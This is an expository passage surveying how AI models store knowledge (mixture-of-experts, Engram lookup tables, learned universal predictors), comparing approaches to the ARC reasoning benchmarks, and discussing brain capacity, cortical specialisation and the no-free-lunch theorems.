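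*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that as the share of parameters left unused on each token rises, the best model for a given training budget has more parameters in total, uses fewer of them per token, and makes better predictions. Training on each token takes less computation when fewer parameters are used, so the model can learn from more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five training budgets.

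Experts still compute their outputs, even when the text is only a familiar name. An ordinary model may need six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", because it starts with "Wales" and adds the other words gradually. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model a table for such phrases. Their system, Engram, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University.

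1. At each position in the text, take the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn each of these phrases into eight addresses in a set of tables.
3. Fetch the list of numbers stored at each address. Training has set these numbers along with the rest of the network.
4. Compare them with what the network has worked out about the context so far, and add them in with a weight between 0 and 1.

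Engram looks up only the last three tokens, whereas Block's table covered whole conversations. Three tokens can still form nearly 10^15 phrases, far more than Engram's tables can hold, so different phrases sometimes share an address. The eight addresses and the weighting by context reduce the resulting errors.

Cheng and colleagues then divided a fixed number of parameters between experts and lookup tables, keeping the computation per token the same. With about 10 billion parameters, the model predicted best when the tables held roughly 20% of the parameters not used for a given token. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Moving more parameters from the experts to the tables eventually made predictions worse, because a table can't do computation that depends on the wider context. A model with 60% of these parameters in tables was about as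 good as one with no tables.

They also trained four larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| | Dense | Experts | Experts and tables | Experts and larger tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Parameters in tables (billions) | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
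| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding experts, which reduced the loss by 0.134. Replacing some of them with tables reduced it by another 0.012. The tables helped more on BBH than on general knowledge, which is surprising for a store of fixed phrases. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the tables take over work from the early layers, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the fifth layer of the model with tables most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without them.

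Tables can also be stored in slower, cheaper memory, because their addresses depend only on the text and a computer can fetch the entries before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, and the model slowed down by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes placing the tables in a shared pool of memory to reduce hardware costs further.

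### Are the experts specialists?

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, despite their name. A single training procedure adjusts the experts and the router together, and the router selects experts again for every token in every layer that contains them. In the model above, it selects six of 72 experts each time, which allows 156 million combinations. A skill such as algebra could therefore be spread over many experts.

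Studies differ on what individual experts do. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), from Mistral AI, reported no obvious division by topic, although the choice of expert followed some patterns of syntax. *OLMoE* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and others, reported strong specialisation by subject area and vocabulary. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and OLMoE has 64 smaller ones, so each finding may be correct for its own model.

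Engram's tables are a clearer case. When Cheng and colleagues switched them off in a trained model, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on a reading test where the text contains the answers. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the network had learned to rely on the tables and had no chance to adapt. Still, the difference between the two tests suggests that the tables mainly hold facts. Engineers chose the tables' form and position, and training supplied their contents.

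### Training on the outputs of random programs

Training can also amortise universal induction, at least partly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Such a sample favours short programs, as the universal prior does. To predict the outputs as well as possible, a network has to weigh all the programs that fit the symbols so far. In principle, its parameters could then store a way to make these predictions without running all those programs for every new sequence.

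The programs used a language with seven instructions, and Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They compared several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. They also trained networks separately on two simpler kinds of data.

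- **Suffix trees.** These sequences came from random trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM predicted them as well as context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for this data.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks,** such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
- **Random programs.** Larger networks made better predictions, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks did better than a bound calculated from shortened versions of the actual programs.

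The last result is weaker than it sounds, because the bound is loose and nobody can compute the ideal predictions for comparison. The transformers also did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, so they had evidently not learned a procedure that works at any length.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether learning from random programs helps with other data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs trained this way carried over some of what they had learned to the suffix trees. This is evidence of reusable patterns, but random programs rarely produce anything like the problems people care about, which are common in books and computer code.

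The exponential factor of universal search also appears here, because the chance of sampling a particular program falls exponentially with its length. If all seven instructions are equally likely, a particular program of nine instructions appears about once in 40 million samples. The networks trained on up to 64 million sequences, so they would probably never have seen a particular program of ten or more instructions. Grau-Moya and colleagues found a way of sampling that made interesting programs 137 times more common, which has about the same effect as shortening each one by seven bits. To predict the output of a longer program, a network has to generalise from shorter ones, and Grau-Moya and colleagues give no guarantee that it will.

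Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network with a small average error can still have a large error in a particular environment. If its predictions are worse than the ideal ones by a total of η bits, averaged over all environments according to their prior weights, its extra error in an environment of complexity K can still be of order η × 2^K.

Their construction uses an opening sequence that has probability q under the ideal predictor. Whenever this opening occurs, the flawed predictor guesses at random for the next η/q symbols. This adds at most η to the average error because the opening is so rare. But in an environment that always begins this way, the predictor always makes these random guesses, which last for about ten million symbols when η = 0.01 and q = 2^(−30).

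This is a worst case, and Li and Teng don't claim that ordinary training produces such a predictor. When they average over environments, weighted by the prior, the extra error is only of order η. They suggest that this gap between worst-case and average error helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks but can fail badly on rare tasks. A trained network answers quickly, but its error may grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, much as the running time of universal search grows with the complexity of the solution.

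The remedy is to train on more examples of the neglected tasks. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of order log C + C × η. With η = 0.01 and C = 1,000, both terms are about 10, so the network would do reasonably well. If a task is a billion times as common in use as in training, the second term rises to ten million.

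## ARC puzzles: program search, small networks and large models on the same tasks

Trained networks do best on tasks that resemble their training data. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles meant to test people and computers on tasks they have not seen before. Researchers have tried exhaustive program search, very small networks and the largest language models on it. The results allow a rough comparison of what each approach stores and how much computation it needs per answer.

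### A task and its rule

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, typically three, and then a new input grid whose output the solver has to work out. In this small example, each digit stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 100 / 200 / 000 | 001 / 002 / 000 |
| Second pair | 030 / 330 / 004 | 030 / 033 / 400 |
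| Test | 500 / 550 / 006 | ? |

The first pair fits two rules, mirroring the grid from left to right and moving everything two cells to the right. Only mirroring fits the second pair, so the answer is 005 / 055 / 600. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, which allows 10^900 answers of the largest size. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence if designers or training data supplied the solutions in advance. Each ARC task therefore has its own rule, and some tasks stay secret. The tasks need no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas about objects, counting,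 shapes and goals, which children usually acquire before age four. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.

### Searching over hand-written operations

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC competition, held in 2020, with a program that used no machine learning. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how it works. Wind wrote 142 functions that each transform a grid. The program applies them to the input grids and then to the results, storing the grids it produces. It then looks for a combination that reproduces the example outputs. According to *Formal Fields* (2020), Wind's entry searched for programs four instructions long and solved 20 of the 100 hidden tasks.

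The length of the solution matters far more than the number of functions. The next table assumes that a computer tests a million candidates a second.

| Operations available | Steps in the solution | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10^8 | 100 seconds |
| 142 | 4 | 4 × 10^8 | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 8 | 10^16 | 317 years |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10^16 | 317 years |

Suppose a rule takes eight steps to write using a set of 100 basic operations. A designer adds 42 new operations, each of which replaces two steps, and the rule now takes four. Having more operations to choose from at each step makes the search four times longer, but halving the number of steps makes it 100 million times shorter. In Levin's terms, the program shrinks from 53 bits to 29.

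The last row of the table shows why the designer has to choose operations well. With an operation for each of the 10,000 possible pairs of basic operations, the rule would still take four steps, but the search would be as long as before. To shorten the search, the designer has to know which few combinations are useful. Wind learned this by solving 200 ARC tasks by hand, as *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) reports, and then wrote functions that stored what he had learned.

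The same paper tested Wind's program on 31 tasks that involve moving objects. It searched an average of 2.2 million distinct grids on the tasks it solved. It found programs that fitted all the examples for 21 tasks, but these gave the right answer for the test grid on only 15. A few examples are therefore a weaker check than the verifier that Levin search assumes.

A search can reach longer solutions if it is guided toward promising partial solutions. *MADIL* (2025) favors partial descriptions that compress the example grids most. It found descriptions with up to 46 elements, whereas exhaustive searches stop at a depth of three or four. Even so, it solved only 59 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, while Wind's program solved 117 with a shallower search but better operations.

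Computers can also learn operations. DreamCoder, which Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted to ARC, writes programs for some tasks, adds the operations it has learned to its programming language, and trains a network to guide the next round of search. Their version solved three times as many tasks as earlier work with DreamCoder, but the best ARC solvers then still relied on hand-written rules.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) doubted that this kind of search would come close to human performance, even with many more operations. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), however, simple program search could already have reached 49% in 2020, which is higher than the 2020 result suggests. In 2025 the original set of tasks became ARC-AGI-1 and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed. Its designers removed or changed tasks that were too easy for brute force, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic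 Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

### A network fitted to a single puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) applied the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity by looking for a short program that prints every grid in a puzzle. The program can print anything for the missing grid. A program that contains the puzzle's rule doesn't need to list the outputs cell by cell, so the shortest program should also fill in the missing grid correctly.

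The CompressARC system considers only programs that use a small neural network to turn a list of random numbers, z, into grids. For each puzzle, it works as follows.

1. Start with a network of 76,000 random weights.
2. Draw z from a distribution that training can adjust, and use the network to compute probabilities for the colour of every cell.
3. Estimate the program's length as the number of bits needed to specify z, plus the number needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids.
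4. Adjust the weights and the distribution of z slightly to reduce this length.
5. Repeat 2,000 times, then read off the missing grid.

The estimate counts the weights only as a constant, although 76,000 weights could store far more than one puzzle. The network's design makes it hard to store a puzzle in them, because it treats all colours alike and all rotations and reflections alike. Anything particular to the puzzle, such as which colour belongs on the left, has to come from z and adds to the length.

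In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After 350 steps, CompressARC had the right colours in the outer boxes. By the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of z held any information. They encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched colours with directions.

Writing out the short program itself would take a computer time exponential in the number of bits that specify z. CompressARC avoids this because it needs only the program's estimated length, which a formula provides. Its training can fail, as with other networks. In some repeated runs on the box puzzle, training lost one of the four necessary parts of z, and those runs usually didn't recover the right answer.

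CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Liao and Gu acknowledge that they heavily engineered their network, using the public training puzzles to guide the design. The system therefore has built-in knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like, even though it has no pretraining.

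### A tiny network used many times

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, has 7 million parameters in two layers. It keeps a current answer and a separate list of numbers for intermediate results. In each cycle, it updates the intermediate results six times and the answer once. A full run consists of up to 16 rounds of three cycles, so the same network runs up to 336 times. This saves parameters but requires more computing steps.

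The model scored 44.6% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. But the comparison favours the small model because it trained specifically on ARC puzzles, with 1,000 variants of each made by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids. Training took about three days on four H100 processors, or about 43 minutes of one processor's time for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles.

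Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a published copy of the model that scores 40% with a vote among its answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle, but 29.25% with a single answer. Most of the repeated updating contributed little, since the model reached 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. On hard Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a version with more recursion scored 87% and one with very little scored 63%.

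The model also learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle's identifier. When Roye-Azar and colleagues kept the grids the same but supplied the wrong identifiers, the score fell to zero. They suggest that each identifier works like a key to a stored program for that puzzle, which the small network then runs. If so, the model would need more training before it could solve a new puzzle, and the 7 million parameters don't include everything it stores.

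### Language models that write programs

A language model can search over programs in an ordinary language such as Python. ARC Prize (2024), which runs the benchmark, reported that Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each task. If the model finds a 500-character (4,000-bit) program about once in 2,048 attempts, the program's effective length is only 11 bits, since 2^11 = 2,048. Training on human code guides GPT-4o's search, as solving 200 tasks by hand guided Wind's, but it covers far more than grid puzzles.

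Each doubling of the number of candidates raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Later systems were designed to make better use of their attempts. Jeremy Berman (*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 functions per task, including revisions of the best earlier ones, and scored 53.6%. The rules allowed $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 each. A similar system from Imbue (2026) runs for up to 16 rounds but stops once two solutions score well enough, so most tasks take much less time.

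Like Schmidhuber's OOPS, Eric Pang's system keeps a library of programs from earlier tasks. According to project notes on Context7, it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.56 a task.

Extra search can still help a strong model, but it is expensive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a task. The company Poetiq added a procedure that repeatedly checks and improves the answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a task. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, trained its model on artificial puzzles in advance, adjusted it to each new task, and scored 24% at $0.20 a task.

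### Large models on the first two ARC sets

OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and cost more than $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize now lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% for $0.52 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper. The table compares Gemini with the other approaches.

| System | Stored before the puzzle arrives | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's search | 142 hand-written functions | private | 20% | about 2.2 million grids, on movement tasks |
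| CompressARC | a network design; 76,000 weights fitted afresh | public evaluation | 20% | 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters and the puzzle identifiers | public evaluation | 44.6% | 43 minutes of training on an H100 |
| GPT-4o writing programs | undisclosed number of parameters | public leaderboard | 43% | 2,048 programs |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing programs | undisclosed number of parameters | public leaderboard | 53.6% | at most $20 |
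| o3 | undisclosed number of parameters | semi-private | 87.5% | over $200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed number of parameters | semi-private | 98% | $0.52 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable because the task sets differ. Wind's program and CompressARC both scored 20%, but Wind's program solved about 29% of the public evaluation tasks on which CompressARC got its score. The 2020 competition also allowed three attempts instead of two. The prices for large models are what users pay, so they don't measure how much computation went into training.

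On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI's own table gives 95.0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. For each task in this set, at least two ordinary people had found the solution without training. Large models have therefore nearly closed the accuracy gap with people on both sets.

How they did so is less clear, because they may have trained on many similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, ARC's colours for those numbers. The researchers concluded that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still learn the general style of the puzzles, so a benchmark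 meant to limit the value of stored knowledge may now partly reward it.

Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI systems could reason reliably only in areas their training covered well, and that people don't have this limit. Later scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't settle whether they were right, because training that covered similar tasks could explain those scores.

### Interactive puzzles and working memory

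ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces fixed examples with small interactive environments. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark was also designed to compare how many actions people and AI systems need. An agent that forgets what it has tried may waste actions repeating it.

When the benchmark came out, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to ARC Prize. A month later, ARC Prize posted a score of 95.3% for an agent with as much human knowledge as possible built into its harness, the software that connects a model to the environment. As in 2020, people could supply the missing knowledge by hand. OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and the ability to run code, scored only 5.2% in May.

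By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another, called the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's score therefore depended heavily on the harness, plausibly because the Provider Adapter gave it better working memory.

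Tycho, a system that also keeps one growing conversation for each game, fits this explanation. It can have another component write a program that simulates the game, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 100% for $2,986 in July 2026. But the developers reported this score themselves, and it comes from public demonstration games they could study while building the system.

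The two Astra scores don't measure the effect of memory alone, because the harnesses may also differ in their instructions or in how much the model can think before each action. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to run the same model with the same instructions and thinking budget, and change only what it can remember from one action to the next.

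## The human brain: specialised regions, a general learner, or both

People solve ARC puzzles without training, and the same brain learns to speak, cook and prove theorems. It runs on about 20 watts, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought*, so general intelligence doesn't need enormous resources to run. But evolution and years of experience have shaped the brain before it meets a new problem. Researchers disagree about how much of its ability comes from parts that evolved for particular tasks and how much from a general way of learning.

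### What the brain has to work with

| | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 62 to 95 billion | only nine brains counted |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 10^14 to 10^15 | synapses per neuron |
| Storage | about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes | usable bits per synapse |
| Operations per second | 10^15 to 10^17 | what counts as an operation |
| Power | 20 watts | small |
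| Genome | 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes | the share that matters for the brain |

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared them with five female brains from a later study and found no overlap between the two sets of counts. He concluded that the data don't justify a single figure. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the estimate against criticism of the sample size. The figures for synapses, storage and operations per second are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so this dispute hardly affects them.

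*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates that each synapse can hold 5 to 10 bits. Dividing by ten to allow for redundancy leaves about one bit per synapse, or 10^15 bits in all. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure eight times as high.

The brain doesn't do arithmetic as a computer does, so its speed in operations per second is only a rough equivalent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer working in a similar way could match the brain's abilities with 10^15 operations a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes 10^16 as its central value. Copying a particular brain could require far more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range from 10^15 to 10^30, which is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

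By Carlsmith's estimate, one H100 processor is about as fast as a brain. But it draws up to 700 watts, and its 80 gigabytes of fast memory are less than a thousandth of the brain's estimated storage, so the brain has a very large memory for its speed. In thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, the brain would perform 10^24 operations, roughly 1/500 of the estimated computation for training Grok 4. AIXI-tl would need a full second of the brain's computation to run every 50-bit policy for a single step.

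### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair carries two bits because there are four possible letters. The brain's estimated storage is 160,000 times larger than the whole genome, and much of the genome either has no known function or serves other organs. Evolution therefore can't have set each synapse separately.

This gap suggests that most of the brain's store is learned, but doesn't prove it. A genome can apply one wiring rule across a whole region, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi. Chance also affects which neurons connect. To fill 10^15 bits with experience in thirty years, a person would have to store a million bits every second.

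People seem to remember far less than that. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of memory for text, pictures and words to estimate that an adult retains about 10^9 bits, which is less than the genome contains. His tests may have missed much of what people learn about seeing and moving. Even so, some synapses that could store a bit may not store anything learned.

### Regions for faces

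Face recognition is the best-known case of a specialised region. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned the brains of 15 people looking at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to faces than to objects.

Injuries, unlike scans, can show whether the brain needs this patch to recognise faces. After damage to it, some people can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise most objects, a condition called prosopagnosia. One man with the condition took up sheep farming and learned to tell his sheep apart better than he could tell people apart.

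Recognising faces and recognising objects must depend on partly separate tissue. After a head injury, a patient known as C.K. couldn't recognise many everyday objects, yet he recognised faces normally. When researchers showed him a painting of a face made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the face but not what it was made of. If faces were simply the hardest objects to recognise, an injury that impaired his recognition of objects would have impaired his recognition of faces too.

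Other tissue can't always take over from a damaged area, even in a very young brain. A boy known as Adam had meningitis when he was one day old, which damaged the underside of both halves of his brain. At 16 he still couldn't recognise faces, though he was much better with objects. He is only one patient, but his case is hard to explain if any part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can learn any task.

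The face region also needs experience to develop. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported raising three monkeys without letting them see a face. The monkeys did not develop normal face regions, but they did develop regions that responded to hands, which they saw all the time.

Human babies adapt to the faces around them too. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* recounts that six-month-olds tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay treats this as strong evidence against general algorithms for perception. That doesn't follow, because a general learner that saw only human faces would also become better with human faces than with others.

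### Cortex that takes on other work

In people born blind, the visual cortex receives no signals from the eyes. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found in 1996 that it becomes active when people blind since early life read Braille. The following year, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made more mistakes, but sighted people identifying raised letters by touch did not. A woman blind from birth lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal. Her visual cortex had evidently become necessary for reading by touch.

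Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this flexibility more directly by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly.

To test whether the animals could see with their auditory cortex, the group rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they later showed lights to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets still did so after the researchers destroyed the ordinary visual pathway on that side, and became blind on that side only when the researchers also removed the auditory cortex. Their vision through the auditory cortex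 was coarser than normal, perhaps because the surgery was crude or because the auditory and visual cortex differ from birth.

These results suggest that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways and that their inputs largely determine what they become. This would explain why each region is in nearly the same place in everyone, since genes guide the main nerve pathways. But similar learning methods don't make regions fully interchangeable, as Adam's case shows. The experiments also provide little evidence about older structures outside the cortex, such as those that control fear, reward and the timing of movement.

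### Evolution as a search

Even if the genome contributes only a small part of what the brain stores, evolution needed a very long search to find that part. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past performed about 10^41 operations, assuming about 10^25 operations a second across all animals alive at one time, over about 10^16 seconds. That total is equivalent to about 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's.

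With 10^41 steps, an exhaustive search could give one step to each program of 136 bits, or 17 bytes. Evolution instead made small changes to organisms that already worked and kept those that survived, which is how it produced a genome of billions of bits. An engineer might need less computation than evolution, which also selected for strength, immunity and much else. But Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate organisms' bodies and surroundings.

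The figure could also be far too low, because intelligent observers will always find a successful search in their past, however unlikely it was. If evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a million, an engineer who repeated the process would need a million attempts on average, or 10^47 operations.

Building on this point, Vanessa Kosoy conjectures in *Computation complexity of AGI design* that the work of finding an intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution could have found such a program only by extraordinary luck, in a universe large enough for that luck to occur somewhere.

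Kosoy divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by chance. Until the hard part appeared, the easy part worked with a crude substitute that could handle only a narrow range of problems. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to the hard part, which would explain how a chimp-like ancestor could give rise to humans so fast. If she is right, engineers will have to copy the hard part from the brain and can improve only the easy part.

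Nobody has identified such a hard part, and Kosoy later called her treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified". She also accepted a reader's point that human-level intelligence might be feasible even if the work required grows exponentially. Octopuses and crows provide some evidence that intelligence didn't require extreme luck, because they evolved their problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, and we would be here even if they hadn't. But neither reached human intelligence, so they can't show that the last step to it was likely.

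Large language models are further evidence against her conclusion, since they acquired broad abilities without anyone copying the brain's wiring. But they learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the results of the hard part without having to do it.

### One general method or many narrow ones?

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that intelligence needs many specialised, interdependent subsystems. Some provide skills such as recognising faces, but many serve other parts of the mind, much as the heart serves the rest of the body, and the mind stops working without them. He blamed AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle behind intelligence. Evolution doesn't favour simple designs, because it can only add to what already exists, and each addition has to be useful at the time.

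He also warned designers against leaving out parts that look too specific. The tissue that recognises faces, for example, may be useful for learning any fine visual distinction. By 2017 his emphasis had changed, and he cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its rules with a single network, as evidence that a simple design could overtake years of human expertise.

Jacob Cannell argued in 2015 that the brain is a universal learner. He thought evolution supplied the learning and reward systems, a rough wiring plan and a few simple circuits, and experience created nearly everything else. His evidence included the rewired ferrets, blind people who use their visual cortex to navigate by echoes, and the success of neural networks with simple designs. In an earlier essay, *Dreams of AIXI*, he had described human thought as one approximation to AIXI's brute-force ideal. When critics objected that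 brain regions are in the same places in everyone, he replied that the cortex nearest the input from the eyes becomes visual. This explains where the regions are, but not why some injuries never heal.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* asks whether one efficient method could work on all the problems that matter in the real world. If so, people who got better at prediction in one field would also get better in others, whereas if intelligence is an ensemble of narrow methods, people would have to learn each field separately. The essay favours the ensemble because people who practise chess, typing or the piano develop brain circuits for those skills.

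But something has to build those circuits. One reader pointed out that a mind with a fixed set of skills differs greatly from one that can create new specialised skills as needed. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to describe the second kind. That brings it close to Cannell's view, in which a general process also produces specialised parts. Improving that process would help a person learn every new subject faster, even though getting better at chess would not help with French. Trained networks are similar, since one training procedure produces experts that are at least partly specialised.

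In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether generalists are worth building. He imagined scoring a mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, then multiplying the scores to measure its power. A generalist with 10 in each has a power of 1,000, while a specialist with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. Joining two specialists might not help if their parts interfere with each other.

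Armstrong chose these numbers to illustrate a possibility and had not measured them. He still thought general intelligence was feasible. One reader suggested that the closest thing to a general module might be one that acquires skills, producing a specialised module for each new field. Another reader noted that people became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution produced any species specialised for those jobs.

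Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposes replacing AIXI-tl's exhaustive search with heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb suited to the agent's actual goals and environments. He also measures intelligence by reward per unit of computing resources. An agent that earns a reward of 10 with five units scores 2, while one that earns 9 with one unit scores 9.

Goertzel expects such an agent to have distinct parts because acting in the world requires different kinds of knowledge. Facts, physical skills and sensory patterns each suit a different learning method. The parts must also be able to inspect each other's unfinished work, so that one can help when another gets stuck. For example, logical reasoning might narrow down the programs that a search for a new skill has to try. He regards today's designs as specialised by hand, and expects a sufficiently advanced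 AI to do the specialising itself.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some of these authors cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to doubt that one method can work everywhere. David Wolpert and William Macready published the main results for search in 1997. Suppose that a method examines points one at a time, never repeating one, and sees the value of an unknown function f at each point. For any two such methods a and b, and any list of values d that they might see in m examinations,

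Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b).

The sum covers every possible function, with equal weight. Averaged over all of them, no method finds high values faster than any other.

Three boxes are enough to illustrate this. Each box contains a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight arrangements. The table shows how often the first box opened contains a prize.

| Possible arrangements | Open the left box first | Open the right box first |
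|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In the second row, prizes are more common towards the right, so a method that starts there does better. The theorem holds only if shuffling the boxes leaves the probabilities unchanged, and any such pattern breaks that condition. Most possible functions have no pattern, just as most long strings have no short description. But the problems people face usually have patterns, which the universal prior explicitly favours.

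Separate modules have no advantage under the theorem either. A collection of narrow methods, together with a rule for choosing among them, is itself a search method, so it does no better than any other when averaged over all functions. Modules can help only if the world has patterns, and then the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also counts only the number of points examined, so it can't show whether specialised parts would save computing time.

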